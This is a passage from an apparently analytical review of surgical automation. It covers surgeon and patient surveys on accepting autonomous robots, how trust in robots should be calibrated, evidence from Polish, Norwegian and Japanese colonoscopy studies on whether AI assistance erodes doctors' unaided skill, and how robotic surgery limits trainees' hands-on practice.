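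Most robotic assistants are still in preclinical development, although Krieger told Science Friday in 2025 that the FDA had recently approved a camera system that follows an operation by itself. Of the 32 studies in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, about 62% used artificial models, and the rest used computer simulations or animal tissue outside the body.

This trigger also creates a problem for supervision. Thompson's robot hands work to a person when the robot is likely to fail, but the suction robot starts moving an instrument by itself when the person is busiest and has the least attention to spare for watching it. In the experiment, a marker on the screen showed where the suction tool was heading so that users could keep their own instruments out of its way. They still had to keep track of the tool while they sewed.

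## What surgeons and patients would let a robot do

A robot that starts suction by itself is of little use if surgeons switch it off or patients refuse it. Surveys and interviews show what both groups say they would accept. Their answers also matter for safety, because surgeons have to supervise any task they hand over, and the more they trust a robot, the less closely they are likely to watch it.

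### The AI functions surgeons want

Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, asked 53 surgeons how useful they would find different kinds of AI during an operation. The team recruited through a course on keyhole surgery of the stomach and esophagus, held in Utrecht in March 2026, and invited participants to pass the survey on to colleagues. Forty-seven of the 53 surgeons worked in South America or Europe. The paper gives no response rate, which would have been hard to calculate without knowing how many people received the survey.

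Each surgeon saw five pairs of still images from robotic operations on the esophagus. Each pair showed the plain camera view and the same view with an AI's output drawn over it. The surgeons then rated how useful the AI function shown would be "as part of an integrated intraoperative AI assistance system", from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

| Function | Average rating | Standard deviation |
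|---|---|---|
| Recognizing anatomy | 4.57 | 0.54 |
| Detecting structures at risk | 4.45 | 0.72 |
| Guidance from a model that handles images and text | 3.94 | 0.97 |
| Help with decisions | 3.51 | 1.15 |
| Recognizing the current step of the operation | 3.36 | 1.11 |

Anatomy recognition and risk detection scored significantly higher than everything else. The surgeons preferred AI that shows where things are to AI that suggests what to do, and disagreed more about help with decisions. This fits the drilling experiments, in which surgeons got on better with a system that warned them than with a drill that stopped itself.

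But these ratings are a weak guide to what surgeons would hand over to a robot. Surgeons can call a function useful without giving up any control, and even the lowest-rated function averaged above the middle of the scale. All five functions also only display information, and a surgeon who wants an outline around an artery may not want a robot to cut along it.

Asking surgeons to choose between functions is a harder test. For *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level*, Chen, Wang and colleagues surveyed members of the robotics committee of an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons. Only 20 of 55 ranked AI-assisted navigation or guidance as the new robotic function they most wanted, even though people who join a robotics committee are probably keener on such functions than most surgeons.

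Surgeons may also see more promise for AI outside the operation. In *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, a survey of 323 surgeons in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 70% chose research as a promising use in the near future, while 36% chose the operation. *Technology-assisted visceral surgery*, a smaller survey, asked 24 surgeons what could become significant in abdominal surgery within five years. Their median rating was 4 for AI but only 2 for autonomous robots. These ratings are forecasts, so they do not show whether the surgeons would use an autonomous robot if they had one.

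### Differences by experience and specialty

Badaloni and colleagues found no significant differences between surgeons with more and less experience. Fourteen of the 15 most experienced surgeons expected AI to improve surgical performance, as did 14 of the 17 least experienced. With groups this small, the true share expecting improvement could be anywhere from about 33 percentage points higher among the most experienced surgeons to 11 points lower.

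In the larger German-language survey, surgeons with more training were significantly more likely to see promise for AI during operations. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* also concludes that experience appears to affect whether surgeons accept a robotic assistant. Experience probably does affect surgeons' views, but a survey of 53 people was unlikely to detect the effect.

The surgeons in Badaloni and colleagues' survey thought AI would be more useful to fellows (91% chose them) than to consultants (70%). Fellows may well need more help, but they are also less able to tell when the AI is wrong.

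Comparisons between specialties are harder to interpret. *Adoption Readiness of AI-Based Robotic Surgery in Head and Neck Disciplines* covers 150 surgeons from four specialties, including 42 oral and maxillofacial surgeons and 38 ear, nose and throat surgeons. These surgeons showed a high level of knowledge about AI-driven robotic surgery, whereas 83% of the surgeons in Badaloni and colleagues' survey rated their own knowledge of surgical AI as average or worse. Readiness to adopt a technology is also a broad idea, since an ear surgeon and a bowel surgeon could be equally ready for AI but want to hand over quite different subtasks.

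### Which subtasks might come first

Most proposals for automating particular subtasks come from expert reviews, which reflect their writers' judgment rather than a poll of surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* calls the camera view and exposure (holding tissue aside so that the surgeon can see) natural places to start, because automating them relieves surgeons of routine work without replacing their judgment. For chest surgery, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* suggests automating camera positioning, holding tissue aside, sealing standard vessels and firing a stapler along a boundary that an AI has identified. It adds that breathing movements and nearby large vessels are likely to delay all of these steps.

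Surgeons would have to supervise these subtasks in very different ways. If a robot points the camera the wrong way, the surgeon usually sees it at once and can move the camera back. A robot that holds tissue aside can tear it, but the surgeon may notice the tension building. A surgical stapler closes and cuts tissue within moments, so the surgeon would have to judge its position before it fires. By this reasoning, surgeons should first hand over the steps they can easily undo.

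A robot that controls the camera, however, also limits what the surgeon can notice, because the surgeon supervises through that camera. Automating the camera therefore affects surgical judgment, even if the robot never touches tissue.

Another consideration is how thoroughly the robot can be tested beforehand. Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and co-founder of Semaphor Surgical, discussed this at a conference in Las Vegas in November 2026. According to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), he gave examples from eye surgery and orthopedics in which a machine carries out a precisely specified plan. Much of the evidence for such a machine's safety is that it is well calibrated and repeats its movements accurately. A robot that makes decisions as conditions change also needs testing across the range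 of anatomy, events and operating rooms it may encounter.

Unberath's team does some of that testing in a digital copy of an operating room, where a robot can attempt a task many times without putting anyone at risk. In his example, a simulated humanoid robot cleared away bottles after a procedure, and the team then tried the task with a physical robot in a mock operating room. This approach can reveal conditions in which a robot fails, but only if someone thought to include them in the simulation or the physical test happens to expose them.

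His distinction also makes the surveys harder to interpret. A surgeon who agrees to use a "validated" robot may be thinking of a bone mill that follows a fixed path. "Validated" means much less for a robot that decides where to cut, unless the surgeon knows what kinds of patients and problems the tests covered.

### Feeling in control and finishing faster

Surgeons already delegate part of their work to people. Neurosurgeons, for example, often have both hands occupied while they look through a microscope, so they ask someone else to change its settings. Hummel, Burzer and colleagues built an earpiece that lets surgeons control the microscope themselves by clicking their teeth, and compared this with delegation (*NeuroClick*, September 2026). Different patterns of clicks switched on fluorescent light, focused the microscope or took a picture.

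Twenty neurosurgeons tried both methods in a real operating room, on a block of gelatin with 40 thumbtacks in it. They had to remove 20 tacks that they could identify only by their glow under fluorescent light. They were allowed to remove them only with that light off, so they had to keep switching it on and off. In one round they used the earpiece, and in the other they asked a physician assistant who routinely did this kind of work.

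| Median | Earpiece | Asking the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Felt able to control the microscope autonomously (1–5) | 4 | 2 |
| Thought the method would be safe with patients (1–5) | 4 | 4 |
| Time to finish | 146.5 seconds | 136.5 seconds |
| Errors | 0 | 0 |

Surgeons felt more in control with the earpiece but finished sooner when they delegated, and both differences were statistically significant. Even so, 55% of them associated the earpiece with possible time savings, and one said, "I clearly have a speed advantage".

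They may have been right. The assistant in the experiment had nothing else to do, and several surgeons pointed out that in ordinary operations nobody may be free to help. The median times differed by only about ten seconds, so an assistant who kept the surgeon waiting longer than that in total would lose the advantage. The surgeons had also just learned the click patterns, and seven of the 20 mixed them up. Four found that some commands did not work. With practice, the surgeons might have become faster.

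The autonomy ratings reflect the difference between the methods more than the surgeons' preferences. The surgeons rated whether they could control the microscope "autonomously", and a person who has to ask someone else can't. In interviews, the surgeons' preferences depended on training, how reliably the earpiece worked and whether an assistant would be available.

Like the human assistant in this experiment, a robotic assistant would always be available. It might save time even if surgeons disliked giving up control, or it might slow them down even if it felt convenient. The study can't show which, because a person understands a request and notices when it makes no sense, and a robot may not. But it shows that a hospital choosing between robots should time operations and count errors as well as ask surgeons what they prefer.

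### What patients expect of the surgeon

Patients can refuse a robot even if their surgeon likes it. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. An interviewer first described robots that can perform some actions without the surgeon's control. The team avoided the term AI so that people would think about the robot rather than other medical uses of AI, such as diagnosis or transcription.

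Overall, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such an operation. The team counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness. Willingness depended heavily on what the robot would control. It was 43% for control over the instruments according to the main text, or 46% according to the abstract, and 14% for decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Several people would accept a robot for removing an appendix but not for brain surgery.

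The patients also rated how much control the surgeon and the robot should each have. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over everything, and 38% wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments, so at least some wanted both. This makes sense if the robot does the work and the surgeon can overrule it at any moment. But the authority to overrule the robot doesn't help when the surgeon fails to notice an error.

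All 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot did the work. They wanted the surgeon to watch over it, adapt to surprises and step in if necessary. Presence is the easiest of these to promise and check, but it is little evidence that the surgeon would recognize a bad cut in time.

Patients worried that surgeons would come to depend on robots and lose their skill. A 46-year-old woman asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators. Asked what they would need to know before agreeing, 98% of patients wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot, 86% about the team's experience with robotic surgery, and 74% how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure.

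Some of the benefits patients hoped for are in tension with these expectations. They thought robots could bring surgery to places with too few surgeons, but a robot that needs a surgeon in the room can't do much about a shortage. They also thought a robot would help a tired surgeon. It may well reduce the physical work, but supervising it is also demanding.

The percentages are uncertain. Only 9.7% of eligible patients took part, all from one hospital. With 50 people, the 56% is compatible with a true figure between about 42% and 70%. The introduction also mentioned several benefits of these robots, which may have made people more willing. Eight of the 50 did not know whether a robot had been used in their surgery, which suggests that patients do not always learn, or remember, what they agreed to.

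Surveys of the public use similar words for different machines. In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, which covers 1,221 people, a "semiautonomous" robot gives the surgeon guidance but never acts by itself. Respondents viewed autonomous surgery less favorably. The robots that Wu and colleagues described would be closer to autonomous by that survey's definitions, so the two studies' results can't be compared directly.

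### Trust in words and in behavior

In *Robots for surgeons?*, a study of 197 health workers and potential patients, those who considered surgical robots more reliable were much more willing to have an operation with one (a correlation of 0.78). Both ratings are the same people's opinions, and neither depends on how reliable any robot is.

Three-quarters of the surgeons in Badaloni and colleagues' survey (40 of 53) said they were confident in relying on clinically validated AI during surgery. But 42 of the 53 had never used AI in an operation, so at least 29 of the confident surgeons had never done so. The survey also counted a tool as validated if regulators had approved it for clinical use, which a surgeon might take to include a system like TruDi, for which the FDA required no clinical data.

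People who say in a survey that they trust a robot may still limit what it does. *Human-robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership* (2025) draws on interviews with 11 members of surgical teams, who expressed trust in robots but also described deliberately holding back from them to preserve human authority. A surgeon may also claim to be skeptical and then follow the screen anyway.

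Researchers measure trust in behavior by watching whether people follow a machine, check it or overrule it. *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery* describes an experiment in which participants marked the sella on still images and then saw an AI's outline. More than half of the surgeons relied on the AI enough to change their minds, and participants' average performance improved significantly. Medical students gained most, with the overlap between their marking and the true sella rising by more than 12 percentage points.

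Surgeons may rely on a machine about as often as it is correct and still rely on it in the wrong cases. In the experiment with incision lines that STITCHES summarized, 69% of the lines were correct and surgeons accepted 72% of all the lines they saw, but they accepted most of the wrong ones. Trust protects a patient only if it is lower when the machine is wrong, and general questions about confidence can't show whether it is.

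Trust should also change after a robot makes a mistake. A simple rule from probability theory gives a rough idea of how much:

estimated failure rate = (failures + 1) / (uses + 2)

The rule assumes that the surgeon knew nothing about the robot at first and that every use carries the same risk. After 50 uses without a failure, the estimated chance that the next use will fail is 1/52, or 1.9%. If that use does fail, the estimate rises to 2/53, or 3.8%. After 500 uses without a failure, one failure raises the estimate from 0.2% to 0.4%. The estimate roughly doubles in both cases, but a robot with a long record may still be safer than working by hand. Abandoning it after a single error could therefore be an overreaction, though a surgeon who carries on exactly as before is ignoring useful information.

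How much a surgeon should trust a robot after it fails also depends on why it failed. If blood covered its camera, the surgeon should watch more closely when there is blood and can go on trusting it otherwise. If nobody knows the cause, the surgeon has more reason to be careful in general.

An experiment could test this by having surgeons supervise a robot through a long run of good steps, then one obvious error, and then a mix of good and faulty steps. A comparison group would see the same steps without the obvious error. If the surgeons who saw the error then stop the robot more often during good and faulty steps alike, the error has only made them more cautious. If they catch more faults without interrupting more good steps, they have learned something about when the robot fails.

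## Colonoscopy with AI and the loss of unaided skill

A surgeon may have good reason to trust a robot and still lose the ability to do the work it does. The best evidence on whether this happens in a hands-on procedure comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, a doctor steers a flexible camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for growths on the lining and removing them.

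Colonoscopy is a practical procedure for studying the loss of unaided skill. Doctors perform it so often that a study can cover thousands of procedures, and clinics already record the findings. Clinics can also switch the AI off, which lets researchers see how the same doctors work without it.

The AI analyzes the camera image and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the camera, decides whether the marked spot is a real growth and removes it. Doctors are mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of how well they look is the adenoma detection rate:

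adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies

Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) report in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* that higher adenoma detection rates go with fewer deaths from bowel cancer. But the rate also depends on how many patients have an adenoma, because it does not count the adenomas that doctors miss. If 40% of patients have an adenoma and a doctor finds one in 71% of those patients, the detection rate is 28.4%. It would drop to 22.4% if the doctor found adenomas in only 56% of the patients who had them, or if the doctor still found them in 71% but only 31.5% of patients had any.

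### The fall in detection in Poland

Those two rates, 28.4% and 22.4%, come from the study that started the debate, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centers introduced AI at the end of 2021 in a trial where the date determined whether the system was on or off. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

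| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, including age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, called the result a surprise and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

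The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones) after the introduction of AI as before, 0.063 per colonoscopy compared with 0.062. They found cancer in eight patients after and six before. The drop in detection may therefore have been mostly in less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half in their detection rate.

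### Other explanations for the fall

The date of each colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the unaided group is unlikely to have changed just because doctors kept the AI for certain patients.

A change in who came for a colonoscopy is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the adjustment could cover only what the centers had recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of the unaided procedures. However, the later group also included more men, who have adenomas more often, although it was slightly younger.

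The results with AI on also suggest that something else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost 6 points of unaided detection and AI had added 8, they would have found adenomas in about 30% of patients when using it. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Either the AI helped these doctors much less than it helped doctors in the trials, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would also explain part of the fall in unaided detection.

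Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They suggest that the trials overstate what AI adds, because the doctors working without it in those trials may already have relied on it in other procedures. To check this, researchers would need to know how the same doctors performed before they ever used AI.

Chance may also have inflated the initial rate. The center with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The rate at the other three centers together fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, the rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. After an unusually good three months, doctors often return to ordinary results, whatever equipment they use. Still, the rate fell in all four centers.

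The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Data from centers that did not introduce AI would have shown whether detection was falling over the same months anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after its introduction, compared with 795 in the three months before, so they still had plenty of unaided practice. Someone with decades of experience is also unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like.

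The doctors may have made less effort on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Alternatively, the AI may have changed how the doctors searched. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance over the bowel lining when AI was on. They think doctors start waiting for the AI's box to appear instead of searching systematically. A doctor with that habit could search less thoroughly without AI.

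In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The steady number of advanced adenomas is compatible with this, but the Polish study did not measure how well doctors exposed the lining. It also lacked data on how long they spent looking, which would have helped to show whether they hurried or searched poorly. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating.

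### The Norwegian trial

The most direct follow-up is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each period. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

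The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. It measured the share in which the doctor found at least one growth they judged to be 5 millimeters or larger, rather than the adenoma detection rate.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

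The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on (adjusted odds ratio 1.43), but it apparently taught them little that lasted. Pedersen and colleagues' odds ratio for the last period compared with the first, which takes account of who did the procedures, was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. The group's overall rate suggests that the doctors kept more than half of the gain, but a change in who did the procedures raised that rate. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average starting rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last period. If every doctor had gone back to their own starting rate, the group's rate for that period would have been 35.8%, almost exactly what Pedersen and colleagues observed.

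The unchanged detection rate in this group could conceal a loss of skill. The doctors were on average 17 months further into the study in the last period than in the first, and doctors at that stage of their careers normally improve. In the last period, fewer of their patients had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with lower detection, and the patients were older, which was associated with higher detection. The odds ratio of 1.03 does not adjust for either. If the doctors should have been finding more growths by then, an unchanged rate could mean that using the AI had held them back.

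The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed. The odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall of up to about 5 percentage points can't be ruled out. Detection fell for three of the six doctors and rose for the other three. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, but with a few hundred procedures, even a change that large could be due to chance.

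### Whether Norway contradicts Poland

The Norwegian trial weakens the case that a few months of using AI does lasting damage to an experienced doctor's skill, but it does not show that the Polish result was wrong. The difference between the two results for experienced doctors is just small enough that chance could explain it, and the studies were designed to answer different questions.

The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas in Norway the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse while they alternate between working with and without AI, and recover once it has been removed. A fall that lasted only a few weeks would have had little effect on the Norwegian average for the last period.

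The Norwegian measure would also have missed a loss of skill limited to finding growths under 5 millimeters, whereas the Polish rate included adenomas of every size. AI mostly helps doctors find small growths, so these may also be the ones that doctors stop looking for carefully.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on the AI much, since it did not improve their results. Doctors who benefit little from the AI probably have less to lose when it is removed. Some doctors also found its sound signal disturbing. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, two randomized trials from 2026, also found little overall benefit where doctors were already good at finding adenomas.

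A better test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centers first, then compare colonoscopies done there on days without AI with those done at centers still waiting for it. Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, and more if results varied much between centers.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors also kept switching between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. They analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI, matched so that the two groups of patients were similar. The study involved 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*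 (2026).

Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at working without it, while the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against the Polish finding, but over three years ordinary learning could have hidden a modest loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but points out that the study was done at a single center by a team that included developers of the AI. The editorial also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right because all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced.

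In February 2026, the same journal published a dispute about these data. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found more cancers and dangerous adenomas without AI than with it. They suggested that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 2 centimeters across, too large for AI to make much difference. The team thought the patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture.

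The percentages in this exchange exaggerate the gap. They appear to be shares of all the growths found, and doctors with AI found more harmless ones, which makes the serious ones look rarer. Per 100 patients, the counts in the reply work out to 1.3 cancers without AI and 0.7 with it, and 3.4 high-grade adenomas without AI and 3.1 with it. The difference in cancers remains, but it concerns distraction while the AI is on and provides little evidence about skill once it is off.

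*Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence from Australia. Detection rose from 29.0% to 41.9% among four doctors who used AI in most but not all of their procedures. The study did not report their unaided procedures separately, so the doctors' unaided detection could have worsened while AI raised their overall rate.

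### Doctors who learned with AI

Doctors who start out with AI risk never acquiring the skill, but another Polish study found the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors at one center, three trained with AI and three without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The team looked at each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training.

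The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% compared with 7.1%), which are flatter and easier to overlook. They seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, although the times were missing for 38% of procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues think that the frequent alerts, including the false ones, taught trainees to inspect the bowel carefully.

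The number of doctors matters more here than the number of patients, and the comparison has 6,000 patients but only six doctors. If training with AI made no difference, the three doctors who trained with it would still be the best three of the six one time in 20 by chance. Individual doctors also differ by far more than 5 points. In the first period of the Norwegian trial, the six experienced doctors ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%, so one unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap. The team also did not assign trainees to AI at random, the trainees had several different mentors, and nobody recorded how good they were during training.

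The study is therefore weak evidence that AI improves training, though it shows no sign of harm. The evidence was roughly the same for students who practiced with the self-stopping drill. The Norwegian trial suggests a more modest conclusion, since its less experienced doctors did better with AI and then returned to about their starting level.

Good results with AI can also hide a lack of unaided skill. In the Austrian study by Bernhofer and colleagues, trainees who used AI found adenomas in 42.9% of patients, about the same as experts who used it (39.8%). An earlier group of trainees without AI found them in only 21.5%, though the groups were small and saw different patients. A hospital that looked only at results with AI would have concluded that its trainees were as good as its experts. The study did not test those trainees without AI.

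### From spotting growths to taking over an operation

Of the tasks a surgeon has when supervising a robot, the one most like spotting a growth during a colonoscopy is noticing a fault, the first step in a rescue. Both tasks involve searching an image for something that may not be there. Getting used to software that marks suspicious spots could make the surgeon's search less thorough too.

The implications for surgeons depend on why the Polish doctors' unaided performance fell. If the doctors made less effort on days without AI, a surgeon would probably not have that problem during a takeover, because an emergency commands attention. The surgeon could still make less effort during the long stretches of watching beforehand. If the doctors had instead lost the habit of searching systematically, trying harder might not restore it immediately.

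Colonoscopy provides much less evidence about movement skill. The AI never steers the camera or removes a growth, so doctors who use it keep practicing both. The Polish study includes one rough measure of steering skill, how often the doctor failed to complete the examination. This happened in 4 of 795 colonoscopies before AI and 8 of 648 after, too few to show a change. A robot that places stitches takes away the surgeon's practice at stitching, so the loss of skill could be greater. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite aviation research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. That is closer to a surgeon's problem, although flying a plane by hand is very different from sewing tissue.

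None of the colonoscopy studies measured judgment under time pressure, either. A doctor who sees a possible adenoma usually has time to look again and can remove it or send a sample to a laboratory, but a surgeon taking over from a robot may have to decide within seconds how to control bleeding and whether the robot's last few stitches can stay.

Surgeons may notice a loss of skill more easily than doctors who perform colonoscopies. Those doctors rarely find out that they have missed an adenoma, so they can get worse without realizing it. A surgeon working by hand sees some mistakes at once, such as a torn vessel or a loose stitch, and can correct for them. But a surgeon who only supervises a robot gets this feedback only about the robot's work.

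Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with AI off and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it. Separate checks would work in surgery too, if surgeons did the subtask by hand often enough for a hospital to judge the results. Regular practice may be less effective than it sounds, because the Polish doctors were already doing 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without AI when their unaided detection fell. If AI did cause that fall, a surgeon who prepares one hip in ten by hand to stay in practice may be doing far too few.

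## How trainees learn when the robot or the senior surgeon does the work

The Polish doctors whose unaided detection fell were highly experienced, so if AI was the cause, it weakened a skill they already had. A resident, a doctor still training in a specialty, may instead finish training without ever learning to do by hand what the robot does. The best-known study of this problem looks at the teleoperated da Vinci robot. The senior surgeon does the work with it while the resident mostly watches.

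### Beane's study of surgical residents

Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent two years comparing how residents learned open and robotic surgery at five US hospitals. He then interviewed surgeons and residents at 13 more, all leading teaching hospitals. Senior surgeons considered these residents either high-performing or average. He published the results as *Shadow Learning* (2018). SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), which reprints an article by Beane, reports that the observation covered 94 operations and 478 hours.

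In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands in the patient for most of the work, so residents take part from the start and do more as they improve. *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) explains that with a da Vinci robot, one surgeon can do nearly everything from the console. Residents either stood at the bedside clearing smoke and fluid or sat at a second console, waiting for a turn. When they got one, the surgeon corrected them often and publicly, and kept taking back control. One resident felt "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". In open surgery, a resident who makes a mistake still has work to do.

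Beane said in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) that residents get ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery, but he did not explain how he got that figure. Most finished their training legally allowed to operate with the robot but struggled to do it.

The few trainees who became skilled learned in ways their programs did not intend. Some specialized in robotics early, often in medical school, and neglected general training. Others spent their spare time on simulators and videos; one resident watched the same one-hour recording about 200 times. Many operated on patients with little supervision, for instance under a star surgeon who was overseeing several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part. Beane calls this shadow learning. Once a resident looked competent, senior surgeons gave them more console time, which left less for the others.

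That last finding also makes it hard to tell what produced the skill. Residents who were already talented may have got more unsupervised practice because surgeons trusted them. Beane also relied on surgeons' opinions of who was good and did not test the residents. His account of why residents got so little practice is better supported, because he watched it happen. Whoever or whatever controls the instruments, residents lose practice whenever the senior surgeon can manage without them, and a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot would need their help even less.

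### Trainees' time at the console

Beane did his research in the 2010s, when fewer surgeons had experience with the robot. Newer data come from the robots, which record who is moving the instruments. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 59 lung operations at Ohio State University from 2022 and 2023. Junior trainees took part in 17 and senior trainees in 42.

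| Trainee's average share of the work | By active time | By distance the instruments moved |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors, whole operation | 2% | 0% |
| Seniors, whole operation | 23% | 15% |
| Seniors, cutting the ligament below the lung | 42% | 39% |
| Seniors, freeing the pulmonary artery | 14% | 10% |

The senior trainees were in their sixth or seventh year after medical school, yet they did more than half of the operation, measured by time, in only six of 42 cases. These shares may overstate how much of the work they did, because a beginner takes longer and moves the instruments further to do the same work. But four of the eight were visitors from another specialty, whom the surgeons may have trusted less, and the study left out the simplest lung operations, which trainees can do more easily.

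Surgeons have some reason to limit how much trainees do, because patients lost slightly more blood when trainees did more. The paper reports an increase of 2 to 3 milliliters per percentage point of the trainee's share, but this can't be right because the average loss was only 32.5 milliliters. Its other figures fit an increase of about 3 milliliters per ten percentage points, which is hardly a danger to the patient. Operations did not take detectably longer when trainees did more.

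Robots are probably not the only reason trainees have a small role. Guo and colleagues cite records from US veterans' hospitals in which the share of chest operations done mainly by residents fell from 3.7% in 2004 to 0.5% in 2019. But residents' share also fell in most other specialties.

Surveys in Europe suggest that many trainees rarely operate at the console. The 60 trainees in *Robotic Surgical Training in the Northern Deanery* (2026), from northern England, had assisted at the bedside in a median of 20 robotic operations but had done any part of the surgery at the console in a median of zero. Of 148 Dutch residents in *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents* (2025), about 86% had never been the main surgeon at the console. Such surveys depend on who answers and include people early in their training, but the console records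 from Ohio suggest the same thing.

### Fewer open operations

Trainees also have fewer chances to practice open surgery, which they could become good at even if they did little at the console. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* shows that the number of hysterectomies per US resident stayed the same from 2018 to 2024, but residents did fewer through an abdominal incision or the vagina and more by keyhole surgery.

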